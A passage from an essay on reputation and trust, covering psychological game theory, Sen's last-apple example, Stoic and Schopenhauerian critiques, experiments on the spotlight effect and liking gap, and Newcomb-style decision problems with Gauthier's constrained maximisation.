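where $\theta$ measures how guilty she feels for each dollar by which she lets him down. If $\theta$ is above 1, holding back a dollar costs her more in guilt than it saves, so she tips exactly what she thinks he expects. That might be 3 dollars in one country and 8 in another. If $\theta$ is below 1, she tips nothing anywhere. The driver has no move to make, so in an ordinary game his expectations could not affect her tip.

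The passenger wants to avoid disappointing the driver, and she could want this without caring what he thinks of her. Carol's case is different, and it is more natural to put the lender's belief straight into her utility function. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) extended the theory to allow this, and to allow beliefs that change during play. In one example, Eva is out of work and her neighbour Fred pays taxes towards her benefits. Fred watches how hard she looks for a job and draws conclusions about her talent. His respect for her depends on those conclusions, and because she wants his respect, they affect how hard she looks.

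Eva can't see into Fred's mind, so she has to estimate his belief. We could therefore model her utility as depending on her estimate instead of on the belief itself. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show that, in a similar case, both versions lead to the same choices. But the two versions describe people who care about different things. Suppose the lender thinks Carol is a crook but, out of kindness, tells her it thinks she is honest, and she believes it. If she cares about the lender's actual belief, she has lost something without knowing it, whereas if she cares only about her estimate, she has all she wanted.

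These games overlap somewhat with ordinary ones. Models with hidden types already include beliefs about fixed traits, such as whether a firm is tough, and *Bayesian Games With Intentions* (2016) notes that these models can let a player's preferences depend to some extent on her opponents' beliefs. But the beliefs in a psychological game can be about conduct, such as how large a tip someone will leave. The theorist can't take those beliefs as given, because they depend on what the players will do, which the theorist is trying to work out.

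Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Expectation vs. Reality*, describe the usual solution, a psychological equilibrium. All the players' beliefs must be correct, including their beliefs about one another's beliefs, and no player can gain by acting differently while those beliefs stay fixed.

### The bravery game

Geanakoplos and colleagues use the bravery game to show how much caring about others' beliefs changes even a simple decision. A man must act boldly or timidly in front of his friends. They have no decision to make, but he cares what they expect of him. Let $q$ be the probability he thinks they assign to his acting boldly. Suppose a bold act is worth $2 - q$ to him and a timid one is worth $3(1 - q)$. Both payoffs fall as $q$ rises, because his friends give him less credit for boldness they expected and are more disappointed if he is timid.

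| What he thinks his friends expect | Value of acting boldly | Value of acting timidly |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly timid ($q = 0$) | 2 | 3 |
| An even chance ($q = 0.5$) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Certainly bold ($q = 1$) | 1 | 0 |

He prefers to be bold when $2 - q$ exceeds $3 - 3q$, which happens when $q$ is above one half. This gives three equilibria. In two of them, his friends are sure he will be timid or sure he will be bold, and he does what they expect. In the third, they think the chances are even, so he is indifferent and can be bold half the time. Any other expectation would be wrong. For example, if they put the chance of boldness at 0.7, he would be bold for certain.

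Only one person makes a decision in the bravery game, and he knows exactly what each act will lead to. In an ordinary decision of that kind, two acts can both be best only if they are equally good. But this game has a timid equilibrium worth 3 to him and a bold one worth 1. He would be happiest if his friends didn't expect courage, but he can't bring that about by acting timidly, because if they already expect courage, timidity is worth 0.

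### Dressing like everyone else

The man in the bravery game cares what his friends expect him to do, but a reputation is more often about what someone is like. *A Theory of Conformity* (Bernheim, 1994) models people who want others to think they have the right sort of tastes, because their status depends on what others believe about their tastes. Nobody can see these tastes directly, so people judge them by behaviour.

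Battigalli and Dufwenberg work through a special case about the brightness of clothes. Each person has a favourite brightness $t$ somewhere between 0 and 2, and all values are equally common. Everyone chooses a brightness $c$ to wear at the same time. The others see it and form an estimate $t_c$ of the wearer's taste. The fashionable taste is 1, and each person's utility is

$$-(t - c)^2 - (1 - t_c)^2$$

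The first term is the discomfort of wearing something other than one's favourite. The second is the loss of status from seeming to have unfashionable taste.

Suppose everyone wears 1. The choice then reveals nothing about anyone, so the best estimate of each wearer's taste is the average, which is 1, and nobody loses status. Whether someone with a taste of 1.5 would do better in her favourite colour depends on what people would think of a colour nobody wears. If they would assume that anyone wearing it has a taste of 0 or 2, she would lose 1 in status to avoid 0.25 in discomfort. Even someone with a taste of 2 would gain nothing by switching to his favourite, because he would avoid 1 in discomfort but lose 1 in status. Everyone can therefore go on wearing 1.

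Now suppose that people learn one another's real tastes after everyone has dressed. The estimate will be $t$ whatever the person wears, so clothes can't affect status, and each person should wear $c = t$ regardless of what anyone else does.

| Favourite brightness | Tastes hidden, wears 1 | Tastes hidden, wears favourite | Tastes revealed, wears 1 | Tastes revealed, wears favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
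| 1.2 | −0.04 | −1 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

With these numbers, everyone happens to be exactly as well off dressing to please themselves and revealing their tastes as they were dressing like everyone else and hiding them, because the discomfort they avoid equals the status they lose.

The uniformity depends on what people infer from an unusual colour. If they took it at face value, the woman with a taste of 1.5 could wear 1.25, losing 0.0625 in comfort and the same in status. Her total loss would be half of what she loses by conforming, so she would do it. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which inference is right when nobody wears the colour, just as it didn't determine what Kreps and Wilson's entrants should infer from a fight when nobody ever fought.

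Conformity also requires people to care enough about status. If the status term counted only a quarter as much, a rebel could never lose more than 0.25, and anyone whose taste was more than 0.5 from the fashion would rather rebel than wear 1. In Bernheim's general model, too, many people conform to a rigid standard if status matters enough, and nobody does if it matters little.

### What others learn after the last move

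The two versions of the clothing game differ only in what people learn after all the choices have been made. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out that in traditional game theory such information never affects the predictions, so theorists don't specify it. It has no effect because each ending's utility is already fixed and nobody has any choices left to make.

This sharpens the introduction's test for intrinsic concern. The test now applies once nobody can do anything for or to the agent. If her choice then changes when only what others will find out changes, and the material results stay the same, she cares about their beliefs for their own sake.

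Suppose Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave are moving abroad and will never borrow again. A bank collects their debts along with those of many other borrowers and pays the lender a single sum. In one version, the bank also sends the lender a list of who paid. In the other, it destroys the list, and the lender can learn almost nothing about any particular borrower from one missing payment among so many.

| | The lender gets the list | The bank destroys the list |
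|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | keep the money | keep the money |
| Carol | repays | keeps the money |
| Dave | repays | repays |

With the list, Carol repays for the same reason as in the introduction. Without it, the lender's probability that she is reliable stays at about 0.5 whatever she does, so she would gain nothing by repaying. Dave behaves just like Carol until the list is removed. The same test would show whether the adviser in the introduction is more like Bob or Carol.

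More information doesn't always make people behave better. The list strengthens Carol's motive to repay because it reveals what she did. If the lender were going to learn her type directly, as people do in the second clothing game, repaying could not change its opinion of her, so she would keep the money.

A negative result from the test doesn't prove that the agent ignores others' beliefs. The taxi passenger, for example, cares about what the driver expected beforehand. She would leave the same tip even if he never found out which passenger left it, so changing what he learns afterwards wouldn't reveal her motive. Outside a model, it is also hard to be sure that nobody will ever respond, which is why experimenters who study audiences work hard to ensure anonymity.

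### The last apple

One objection to preferences like Carol's is that they make choices inconsistent. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that people's preferences can depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. His best-known illustration is a dinner guest who would like an apple. She takes one if the basket holds two, but politely takes nothing if it holds only one.

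This breaks a standard rule of consistent choice. If someone picks an option from a set, she should still pick it after options she didn't choose are removed. The guest takes an apple when there is a second one in the basket, but takes nothing when that same apple is the only one left.

Anyone who cares what others will infer is liable to do this, because what an act reveals depends on the alternatives. Suppose the guest values an apple at 2 and would give up 3 to avoid looking greedy. Taking one of two apples doesn't look greedy, so it is worth 2. Taking the last one does, so it is worth −1, and taking nothing is worth 0. The guest's preferences seem inconsistent only if we call both outcomes "an apple" instead of distinguishing "an apple" from "an apple and a reputation for greed".

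Sen's defenders can reply that if we may redescribe outcomes as we like, no set of choices will ever count as inconsistent. For example, someone who chooses tea over coffee on Mondays and coffee over tea on Tuesdays could say that tea on Monday is a different outcome from tea on Tuesday.

But in the guest's case, we can change the added feature separately. If she leaves the last apple to avoid looking greedy, she should take it when she is alone and nobody will ever know. If she still leaves it, the description was wrong. Perhaps she wants somebody else to have it, or follows a rule about last apples whether or not anyone is watching. Sen's example covers these motives too, so it supports a broader claim than that people care about their reputations. For someone who does care about hers, the redescription seems to me the right reply, since it specifies what she is choosing between and gives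 us a prediction that could fail.

### Too many equilibria, or none without chance

The bravery game has three equilibria, in which the man is brave, is timid, or randomizes between the two, so the theory doesn't help much in predicting what he will do. The same problem arises in another game from Geanakoplos and colleagues, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues work through. An author submits a proposal that goes at random to one of two reviewers. One always rejects. The other gets a payoff of 1 from rejecting and, from accepting, six times his estimate of the probability the author gives to acceptance. He therefore accepts if that estimate is above 1/6.

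If everyone expects the friendly reviewer to reject, the author has no confidence and he does reject. If everyone expects him to accept, the author's confidence is 1/2, since the proposal might go to the other reviewer, and the friendly reviewer does accept. He can also accept a third of the time, which makes the author's confidence exactly 1/6. The author values acceptance at 1 plus twice her confidence, and rejection at minus eight times her confidence. She therefore expects 0 if rejection is certain and −1 if the friendly reviewer always accepts. Of the three cases, she does worst in the one where acceptance is most likely, because her greater confidence makes rejection worse.

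Ordinary games often have several equilibria too, including many of the reputation games in the previous section. Further reasoning about beliefs can sometimes narrow them down. Suppose an investor can end or continue a partnership with a manager. If she ends it, each of them gets 1. If she continues it, the manager can share the profits, which gives each of them 2, or take all 4. He feels guilty about disappointing her, so taking everything is worth $4 - 5\beta$ to him, where $\beta$ is his estimate of the probability she assigned to his sharing.

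In one equilibrium, she expects him to take everything and ends the partnership. But Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009) point out that if she continues it, he should infer that she thinks he is at least 50 per cent likely to share, because otherwise it would not make sense to give up a certain 1 for a chance of 2. So $\beta$ is at least 0.5, taking everything is worth at most 1.5, and he shares. If she can foresee this, she continues. The argument requires him to read her decision as deliberate and her to know how guilty he would feel.

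Other psychological games have the opposite problem. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe one in which the first player can stay, leaving the second with 5, or reach. If he reaches, the second player can take, which gives her 9 and him 1, or give, which gives her 1 and him 9. She wants to return kindness with kindness. Reaching is generous if he expects her to take, which makes her want to give, but grasping if he expects her to give, which makes her want to take. If she cares enough about reciprocity, she won't want to do whatever he firmly expects, so no equilibrium has her taking for certain or giving for certain.

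In an ordinary game where players move in turn and see every earlier move, backward induction always finds an equilibrium without randomising. This game also has an equilibrium, but in it she must randomise between taking and giving. With a reciprocity weight of 1 in Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formula, she takes with probability 3/4, and taking and giving are then each worth 5 to her.

Geanakoplos and colleagues proved that psychological games have equilibria under standard assumptions if players can randomise. De Marco, Romaniello and Roviello (2024), in *On Hurwicz Preferences in Psychological Games*, show that an equilibrium may not exist when players have no single estimate of what others believe and instead weigh the best case against the worst. The failure comes from weighing cases this way, which someone like Carol doesn't do, because she averages over what the lender might think.

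### Whether the theory can be wrong

A theorist who may put any belief into a utility function can explain any behaviour after the fact. She can say that a borrower repaid to look reliable or defaulted to look ruthless. Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019), in *Incorporating Belief-Dependent Motivation in Games*, concede that the general framework gives little guidance on how to model particular motives.

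Ordinary utility theory has the same freedom, since it puts no limits on what people want. In both cases, we can address this by fixing a utility function and checking whether it predicts the next choice. If the lender's good opinion is worth 120 dollars to Carol, she should repay a debt of 100 dollars as she leaves the country, but not one of 130. If she would also repay 130, the opinion is worth more than 120 dollars to her, or she has some other motive.

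Different motives can also lead to opposite predictions about the same game. *Actions, beliefs and feelings* (Attanasi and Nagel, 2008) compares three reasons why the manager in the partnership might share. If he simply dislikes unequal payoffs, what he thinks the investor expected should make no difference. If he feels guilty about letting her down, he should be more likely to share the more he thinks she trusted him. If he wants to repay kindness, he should be more likely to share the *less* he thinks she trusted him, because continuing was then a bigger favour.

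The experiments that Attanasi and Nagel survey found that people who thought their partner trusted them more were also more likely to share, which supports guilt as an explanation. But people who intend to share may assume that others expect it of them. In 2010, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking the first players what they expected and telling the second players the answer. The relation between expectations and generosity almost disappeared.

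## The case that concern for reputation is an error

A utility function can describe Carol's desire for the lender's good opinion without showing that the desire is sensible. Philosophers who think it isn't have mostly argued that other people's good opinion is the wrong thing to want. Psychologists have mostly studied how accurately people estimate what others think of them, and have found that they often do it badly.

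### What is not up to us

The Stoic philosopher Epictetus says in *The Handbook* that our opinions, desires and aversions are in our power, but our bodies, property, reputations and offices are not. He warns that if we treat what belongs to others as our own, we will be frustrated and upset, and will blame gods and men.

A reputation consists of opinions that other people form. Whatever Carol does, the lender may misread its records or listen to gossip, so if she can't be content without its good opinion, her contentment depends on the lender. She can avoid this only by not wanting things that others can withhold. A commentary from Broadview Press adds that this is more than fatalism, because the Stoics thought that events beyond our power follow a rational order, which makes accepting them right as well as prudent.

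Someone who doesn't share that view of the universe has only the argument about contentment, which applies to much more than reputation, since health and property are also on Epictetus's list. If Alice defaults and keeps her 100 dollars, a thief could still take them. So a critic can't use this argument to show that Carol should care about the money rather than reputation.

Many reasonable ends are outside our control. A mother whose son is ill wants him to recover, and it would be strange to tell her to want only to care for him well. Cicero reports the Stoics' answer in *On Ends*, which is that an archer's real goal should be to do everything he can to shoot straight, and that he should prefer to hit the target without treating a hit as a good. But it is hard to see why he should take such care over his shot if it doesn't matter where the arrow lands.

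Expected utility theory treats control as a matter of degree, so Carol's limited control over the lender's opinion makes repaying less attractive without making that opinion worthless. Suppose the bank loses one payment in ten, and the lender, who doesn't know this, takes a lost payment for a default. If the lender's good opinion is worth 120 dollars to Carol, repaying is worth 0.9 × 120, or 108 dollars, which is still more than the 100 dollars she owes. If the bank lost one payment in five, repaying would be worth only 96 dollars and she would keep the money.

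The Stoic argument does give her a reason to consider how wanting something will affect her. If she lies awake wondering what the lender thinks, the lost sleep harms her, though people also lose sleep over money.

### Opinions in other people's heads

Schopenhauer argues in *The Wisdom of Life* that a person's happiness depends on what goes on in his own consciousness, and that the main influences on it are health, temperament and freedom from care. Since other people's opinions exist in their consciousness and can reach him only through how they behave towards him, Schopenhauer thinks a person should be indifferent to those opinions except when they affect that behaviour.

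Schopenhauer grants that we can't get on in the world without a good reputation, so Bob's attitude is close to the one he recommends. He would compare Carol to a miser, who forgets what money is for and wants it for its own sake.

Schopenhauer's main example is Thomas Wix, an apprentice who had murdered his master. At his execution in 1846, Wix bowed twice to the crowd and got a tremendous cheer. Another man executed that year was upset because his jailers wouldn't let him shave. Schopenhauer thinks the rest of us are just as foolish, and that it would be reasonable to care perhaps a fiftieth as much about others' opinions as we do now.

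The argument assumes that nothing can be good or bad for a person unless it affects his experience. In his 1970 essay "Death", Thomas Nagel questions this with the example of a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but are polite to his face. Many people think this is a misfortune for him even if he never finds out. Schopenhauer could insist that the man has lost nothing, but he would then have to say the same of a mother whose son dies abroad, if the news never reaches her.

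Even if Schopenhauer is right about experience, his conclusion doesn't follow. The pleasure of believing that others think well of us is part of our own experience, and he compares a man who hears praise to a cat being stroked. He therefore also needs to show that the anxiety outweighs the pleasure. He claims that nearly half our troubles come from worrying about what people will say, but he supports this with anecdotes, and Wix is a poor example. Wix was going to die whatever he did. Unless he would rather have spent his last minutes preparing his soul, as Schopenhauer thinks he should have, he lost nothing he wanted by bowing to the crowd.

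The comparison with the miser has a similar weakness. Someone may take up the piano to please her parents and come to love music for its own sake, and nobody thinks she has made a mistake. The miser seems foolish because he goes cold and hungry when he could buy coal and bread. To show that Carol is like him, one would have to show that she gives up things she wants more than the lender's good opinion.

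Schopenhauer also argues that most people's opinions are false or stupid, and so not worth our attention. But opinions that are often wrong can still be useful evidence. Suppose a singer thinks she is equally likely to be good or bad, and each listener judges correctly seven times in ten. If one listener thinks she is good, she should be 70 per cent confident that she is. If three listeners independently think so, she should be about 93 per cent confident.

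Because others' judgement can be evidence, we have a reason to want to know what they think, but not a reason to want them to think well of us. If the singer buys the listeners drinks until they all admire her singing, their admiration is no evidence that she sings well. So this argument doesn't justify Carol's concern for her reputation, since she would be just as pleased with a good opinion that was false.

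### When trying to be admired doesn't work

Elster's warning about behaviour designed to impress is part of a wider argument in *States That Are Essentially By-Products* about mental and social states that can come about only as a by-product of actions done for some other reason. Spontaneity is an example, since a person who tries to be spontaneous won't be. Elster calls trying to bring about such a state directly the moral fallacy of by-products. The intellectual fallacy is to see such a state and assume that somebody must have intended it. An observer would commit the intellectual fallacy if he assumed that a borrower with an excellent reputation must have set out to get one, since she may have gained it just by paying her debts.

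Wanting admiration is sometimes evidence that a person lacks the quality that would deserve it. Elster discusses the remark that to invoke dignity is to forfeit it, and says that words like "sincerity" and "wisdom" always sound faintly ridiculous when people apply them to themselves. But a pianist who practises only for the applause may play beautifully and get it.

Bayes' rule can show when an attempt to impress will fail. Suppose half the guests at a charity dinner are generous and half are vain, but everyone gives when others are watching. A public gift is then no evidence of generosity, and the probability that a donor is generous stays at 50 per cent.

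Now suppose that one in five generous donors and four in five vain ones mention their public gifts afterwards. Hearing a donor mention her gift should reduce the probability that she is generous from 50 to 20 per cent. Talking about the gift is self-defeating because vain donors do it more often than generous ones.

People can sometimes get around this indirectly, as Elster discusses at length. For example, someone who wants patients to admire her devotion could train as a doctor and come to care about them, and would then deserve their admiration. The problem hardly arises for Carol, because the lender wants to know whether she pays, and her reasons matter to it only if they help predict what she will do next.

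### How many people notice the T-shirt

Even if there is nothing wrong with wanting a good reputation, people may be bad at judging what affects it. Gilovich, Medvec and Savitsky (2000), in *The Spotlight Effect in Social Judgment*, had fifteen Cornell students put on a T-shirt with a large picture of the singer Barry Manilow, which most students there would find embarrassing. Each wearer briefly entered a room where several other students were filling in questionnaires, and then estimated what percentage of those students could say who was on the shirt. The wearers guessed 46 per cent on average, but the true figure was 23 per cent.

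To test whether people simply overestimate how observant others are, the researchers showed thirty other students a video of the procedure. These students gave much lower estimates than the wearers had, so the wearers' estimates seem to have been higher because they were the ones in the shirt.

People also overestimated how many observers would notice a shirt they liked. Another fifteen students chose between shirts picturing Bob Marley, Jerry Seinfeld and Martin Luther King, and guessed that 48 per cent of observers would be able to name the person. Only 8 per cent could. Gilovich and colleagues suspect that this figure was lower than the one for Manilow because these observers had a more absorbing questionnaire to fill in. If so, the size of the error depends a good deal on what the observers are doing.

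The proposed explanation is that people start from how noticeable something is to them and don't adjust enough for others being less interested. In a further experiment, some students entered the room as soon as they had put on the Manilow shirt, while others first spent fifteen minutes getting used to it. Those who went in immediately guessed that 51 per cent of the people there would recognise Manilow, and those who had waited guessed 37 per cent. This also suggests that people might underestimate how much others notice something when they have stopped noticing it themselves. Gilovich and colleagues give the example of smokers, who are often unaware of how much their smoke bothers people.

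These results are about attention, and only thirty wearers faced real observers whose answers the researchers could count. An observer might also notice an ugly shirt without recognising the singer. But an experiment with 193 students who discussed inner-city problems in small groups found the same pattern for what they said. For example, students expected the others to rank them 2.30 on average for speech errors, where 1 meant the most errors in the group, but the others ranked them 2.96.

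### Judged less harshly, and liked more

People also seem to overestimate how badly others will think of them when they do notice something. *Do others judge us as harshly as we think?* (Savitsky, Epley and Gilovich, 2001) reports four studies of this. Some participants imagined committing a social blunder, others failed at an intellectual task in public, and others knew that observers had heard an embarrassing description of them. In each case, they expected harsher judgements than they got. The researchers think this is partly because people concentrate on the mishap, while onlookers also consider other things.

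People can underestimate how much others like them even when nothing has gone wrong. Boothby et al. (2018), in *The Liking Gap in Conversations*, had 36 strangers talk in pairs for about five minutes, then rate on a seven-point scale how much they liked their partner and how much they thought their partner liked them. Leaving out one pair who turned out to be friends, liking averaged 5.82 and expected liking 5.17. Everyone who gave a rating was also somebody's partner, so the average liking people gave must equal the average they received. On average, then, they underestimated how much their partners liked them, or at least how much their partners said they did.

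How much people liked each other was visible in the conversations. Two assistants rated it from videos, and their ratings predicted how much each person reported liking the other. But the ratings didn't reliably predict how much people thought their partners liked them. In another experiment, with 84 people, participants thought their partners' impressions of them rested on more negative moments than their own impressions of their partners did, and this accounted for part of the gap.

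The gap also appeared in conversations that lasted up to 45 minutes and in workshops for the British public. Among first-year students who shared rooms at Yale, it lasted from September to February but had disappeared by May. In the May survey, Boothby et al. offered half the students a chance to win $100 for accurately guessing what their roommates thought of them. The offer made no difference, which the researchers take as evidence that the students believed what they were reporting. But the gap had already disappeared, so this doesn't show whether people could have corrected the error if they had tried.

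Boothby et al. didn't preregister their analysis plans, so it matters that others have found the same effect. Sprecher (2025), in *Liking gap(s) in getting-acquainted interactions*, combined several of her own studies of first meetings. The gap appeared in the whole sample, which included more than 1,800 young adults according to Mein Naturwissenschaftsblog's *First Interactions* (2025), and it held across the separate studies and conditions. Tissera, Elsaadawy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Psychological and Social Nature of Actual and Perceived Liking Gaps*, had people in one study talk to two different partners and found a gap with both.

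Caring about one's reputation might itself distort one's estimate of it. Margaret Clark, one of the researchers in the 2018 study, suggested in the Association for Psychological Science's *You Probably Made a Better First Impression Than You Think* that people are pessimistic to protect themselves and don't want to assume that others like them before they know. Wolf, Nafe and Tomasello (2021), in *The Development of the Liking Gap*, tested 241 American children between four and eleven and found the liking gap from the age of five, when children begin to worry about how others judge them. This fits Clark's suggestion, although much else changes at about that age.

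The adult data are mixed. In the first experiment by Boothby et al., the gap was 1.14 points for the shyest third of participants and 0.25 for the least shy third, which was too small to distinguish from zero. But people who were especially sensitive to rejection didn't have a larger gap than others, as one would expect if fear of rejection were the cause. With so few participants, neither result is very secure.

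### Knowing one's reputation and still getting it wrong

Psychologists use the term meta-accuracy for how well people know the impressions they make. In a 1993 review, David Kenny and Bella DePaulo concluded that people know fairly well how others see them in general, but are much worse at knowing which particular people see them more or less favourably. People also seem to work out how others see them largely from how they see themselves, which would explain both findings.

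The spotlight experiments contain similar evidence. The number of people whom wearers of the Manilow shirt expected to recognise him correlated at 0.50 with the number who did. In the group discussions, students' predictions of how the others would rank them correlated with their actual rankings at 0.79 for advancing the discussion and 0.34 for speech errors. As Gilovich and colleagues point out, people can be accurate in one way and biased in another. If four people's true ratings are 4, 5, 6 and 7, and they guess 3, 4, 5 and 6, each guess is one point too low, but the guesses put the four people in the right order.

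Whether such an error matters depends on the decision. Suppose Bob underestimates the lender's opinion of him by 0.1, whether he pays early or late. This won't affect when he pays, because that choice depends on the difference between the two opinions. But it might stop him from asking for a loan he would have got. Similarly, the liking gap is probably most harmful when it stops people from ringing a new acquaintance because they think he wasn't interested. PsyPost, describing a study by Tissera and colleagues of twelve speed-dating events, reports that people who think others see them favourably may show more romantic interest in return. Someone who wrongly expects rejection could therefore lose interest in a person who likes her.

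The spotlight effect is a different mistake, in which people overestimate how much an act will change others' opinions. Bob makes this mistake when he puts too much into being punctual for a lender who barely notices dates. Gilovich and colleagues suspect that it also leads to many regrets about things people didn't do for fear of looking bad, such as dancing or joining a team.

### Bad estimates and bad weights

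In the experiments on shirts, blunders and conversations, people made wrong estimates. Schopenhauer's complaint is that they give others' opinions too much weight, which is a different kind of error. A simple rule for someone like Carol shows where each error would enter. She should make a sacrifice of $c$ for her reputation if

$$w\,(\hat p_1 - \hat p_0) > c$$

where $\hat p_1$ is her estimate of the lender's opinion if she makes the sacrifice, $\hat p_0$ is her estimate if she doesn't, and $w$ is the weight she gives to that opinion. With a weight of 180 and estimates of 2/3 and zero, the left side is 120, so she repays her 100 dollars.

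Suppose that the lender is busy and actually has only an even chance of noticing what she does. If it doesn't notice, its opinion stays at 0.5. Its expected opinion is then about 0.58 if she repays and 0.25 if she defaults, so repaying is worth only 60 dollars to her. By her own standards, she is about to waste 40 dollars. Her mistake is like the one the T-shirt wearers made, and telling her the truth should correct it. If she then keeps the money, nothing was wrong with the weight she gave to the lender's opinion.

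An experiment on public speaking suggests that such corrections can help. Savitsky and Gilovich had 77 Cornell students give a three-minute speech, and the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that making people aware that they are oversensitive to how they come across improved their performance. At least some of the harm from the students' worry came from a false belief.

If Carol still repays after learning the truth, she may value the lender's opinion more than we thought. To show that she is biased, we would need evidence that she gives it more weight than she thinks it deserves. An experimenter could ask people in advance how much they would give up for an audience's good opinion, tell them how much the audience will notice, and check that they believe it. If they then gave up more than they had said, and later still thought the original figure was right, they would have lost something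 by their own standards, and misjudging how much the audience would notice couldn't explain it. Someone who allows for the chance that the information is wrong might reasonably give up a little more, so the excess would have to be larger than that caution could justify.

The studies of the spotlight effect and the liking gap didn't test this, because participants made predictions and ratings but didn't have to give anything up. A clear case would be a speaker who knows that hardly anyone will notice her nerves and wants to give talks, but turns down every invitation and regrets it each time.

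## The case for deserving trust rather than seeking it

When Alice, Bob and Carol repay, they do it for a later benefit, either another loan or the lender's good opinion. Dave repays after the lender's belief about him has had its effect. He acts on the view that an agent should do what an accurate observer would have had to predict in order to trust it, and should not worry about the impression it is making now.

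### A lift out of the desert

The best-known example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and offers her a large reward for a lift home, but he can pay her only when they get there. When he lies, a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he won't pay. He knows this, so the driver can tell that his promise is insincere, and he spends the night in the desert.

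Deciding to pay would get the man home, but Parfit argues that nobody can decide to do what he knows he won't do. If the man really can decide to pay, he must already be someone who sometimes acts against his own interests.

In a later version on the forum LessWrong, the traveller will die without a lift, the driver is selfish and an expert at reading faces, and the price is $1,000 from a cash machine in town. In both versions the driver decides before the traveller can pay, and nothing he does later can change what she believed.

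### Two boxes and three theories

Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb, is a purer case of the same kind. As described in the introduction, the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if he expected the player to leave the $1,000 in the open box.

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause. Let $m$ be the player's probability that the million is there. Taking only the closed box is worth $1{,}000{,}000m$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000m + 1{,}000$. Her choice can't change $m$, so she should take both.

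Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good the news would be that one had done it. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, a player who takes only the closed box can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000, while one who takes both can expect 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $101,000. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is right more than about 50.05 per cent of the time.

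Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017. They treat a decision as the result of a procedure that can run in more than one place, much as two calculators give the same answer to the same sum. If the predictor foresaw the player's choice by working through her way of deciding, he reached the same result that she reaches now. She should therefore choose the result that is best when both of them reach it, which is to take only the closed box.

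Functional and evidential decision theory recommend different actions once the driver has brought the traveller to town. The traveller already knows he is safe, so paying would not be evidence of anything good, and an evidential decision theorist keeps the $1,000. A functional decision theorist pays, because the decision procedure he uses now also determined what the driver saw in his face.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Back in town |
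|---|---|---|
| Causal | takes both boxes | keeps the $1,000 |
| Evidential | takes the closed box | keeps the $1,000 |
| Functional | takes the closed box | pays |

Suppose the traveller values his life at $1,000,000 and the driver judges correctly with probability $c$. Being someone who pays has an expected value of $999{,}000c$ to him, and being someone who doesn't has an expected value of $1{,}000{,}000(1-c)$. Paying is the better policy as long as $c$ is at least slightly over one half.

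Dave needs a much better judge. Suppose his loan is worth 150 dollars to him, he owes 100, and the lender judges him correctly with probability $c$. A policy of repaying is then worth $50c$ and a policy of keeping the money is worth $150(1-c)$, so repaying is better only if the lender is right more than 75 per cent of the time. As the repayment approaches the value of the loan, the lender has to be close to infallible.

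A causal decision theorist can agree with much of this. If a pill taken at the roadside would make the traveller pay later, she would tell him to take it, because it would cause the driver to trust him. The theories differ on what he should do in town if he never took a pill.

### Constrained maximisation

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) extends the argument from a single lift to agreements in general. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained*, traces the argument to Hobbes's reply to the "Foole", who sees no reason to keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him.

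Gauthier's test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people can cooperate or defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets $u''$, and if both defect, each gets the smaller amount $u'$. Each person does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

A straightforward maximiser does whatever will bring her the most, so she always defects. A constrained maximiser keeps to a fair joint plan if she expects to do better that way than if nobody cooperated. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, stresses that this depends on her estimate of what others will do. She defects if she thinks her partner will defect, but she cooperates even when her partner's cooperation is already certain. McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*,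 sums up Gauthier's conclusion that, under certain conditions, it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme rather than to do whatever maximises one's utility.

If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers would cooperate with one another and nobody could exploit them. If nobody could see anything, straightforward maximisers would do better. Gauthier thinks people are in between, or "translucent", so that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not perfectly. He uses three probabilities:

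- $p$ is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- $q$ is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will fail to recognise her and be exploited.
- $r$ is the chance that a randomly chosen person is a constrained maximiser.

Everyone gets $u'$ unless something better or worse happens. A constrained maximiser gains $u'' - u'$ if she cooperates with another, which has probability $rp$. She loses $u'$ if a straightforward maximiser exploits her, which has probability $(1-r)q$. Her expected utility is therefore

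$$u' + rp(u'' - u') - (1-r)q\,u'$$

A straightforward maximiser gains $1 - u'$ whenever she exploits someone, which has probability $rq$, so she expects

$$u' + rq(1 - u')$$

The first is greater than the second when

$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1-u'}{u''-u'} + \frac{(1-r)\,u'}{r\,(u''-u')}$$

Suppose $u''$ is 2/3, $u'$ is 1/3, and half the population are constrained maximisers. The first fraction is then 2 and the second is 1, so $p$ must be more than three times $q$. The ratio of $p$ to $q$ would have to exceed about 2.1 if nine people in ten were constrained maximisers, and 11 if only one in ten were.

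This ratio determines how accurately people must judge one another. Suppose each person judges another's disposition correctly with probability $a$. Two constrained maximisers cooperate only if both judge correctly, so $p$ is $a^2$, while $q$ is $1-a$. If $a$ is 80 per cent, the ratio is 0.64/0.2, or 3.2, which is just enough for the half-and-half population. If $a$ is 75 per cent, the ratio is 2.25, which is too low.

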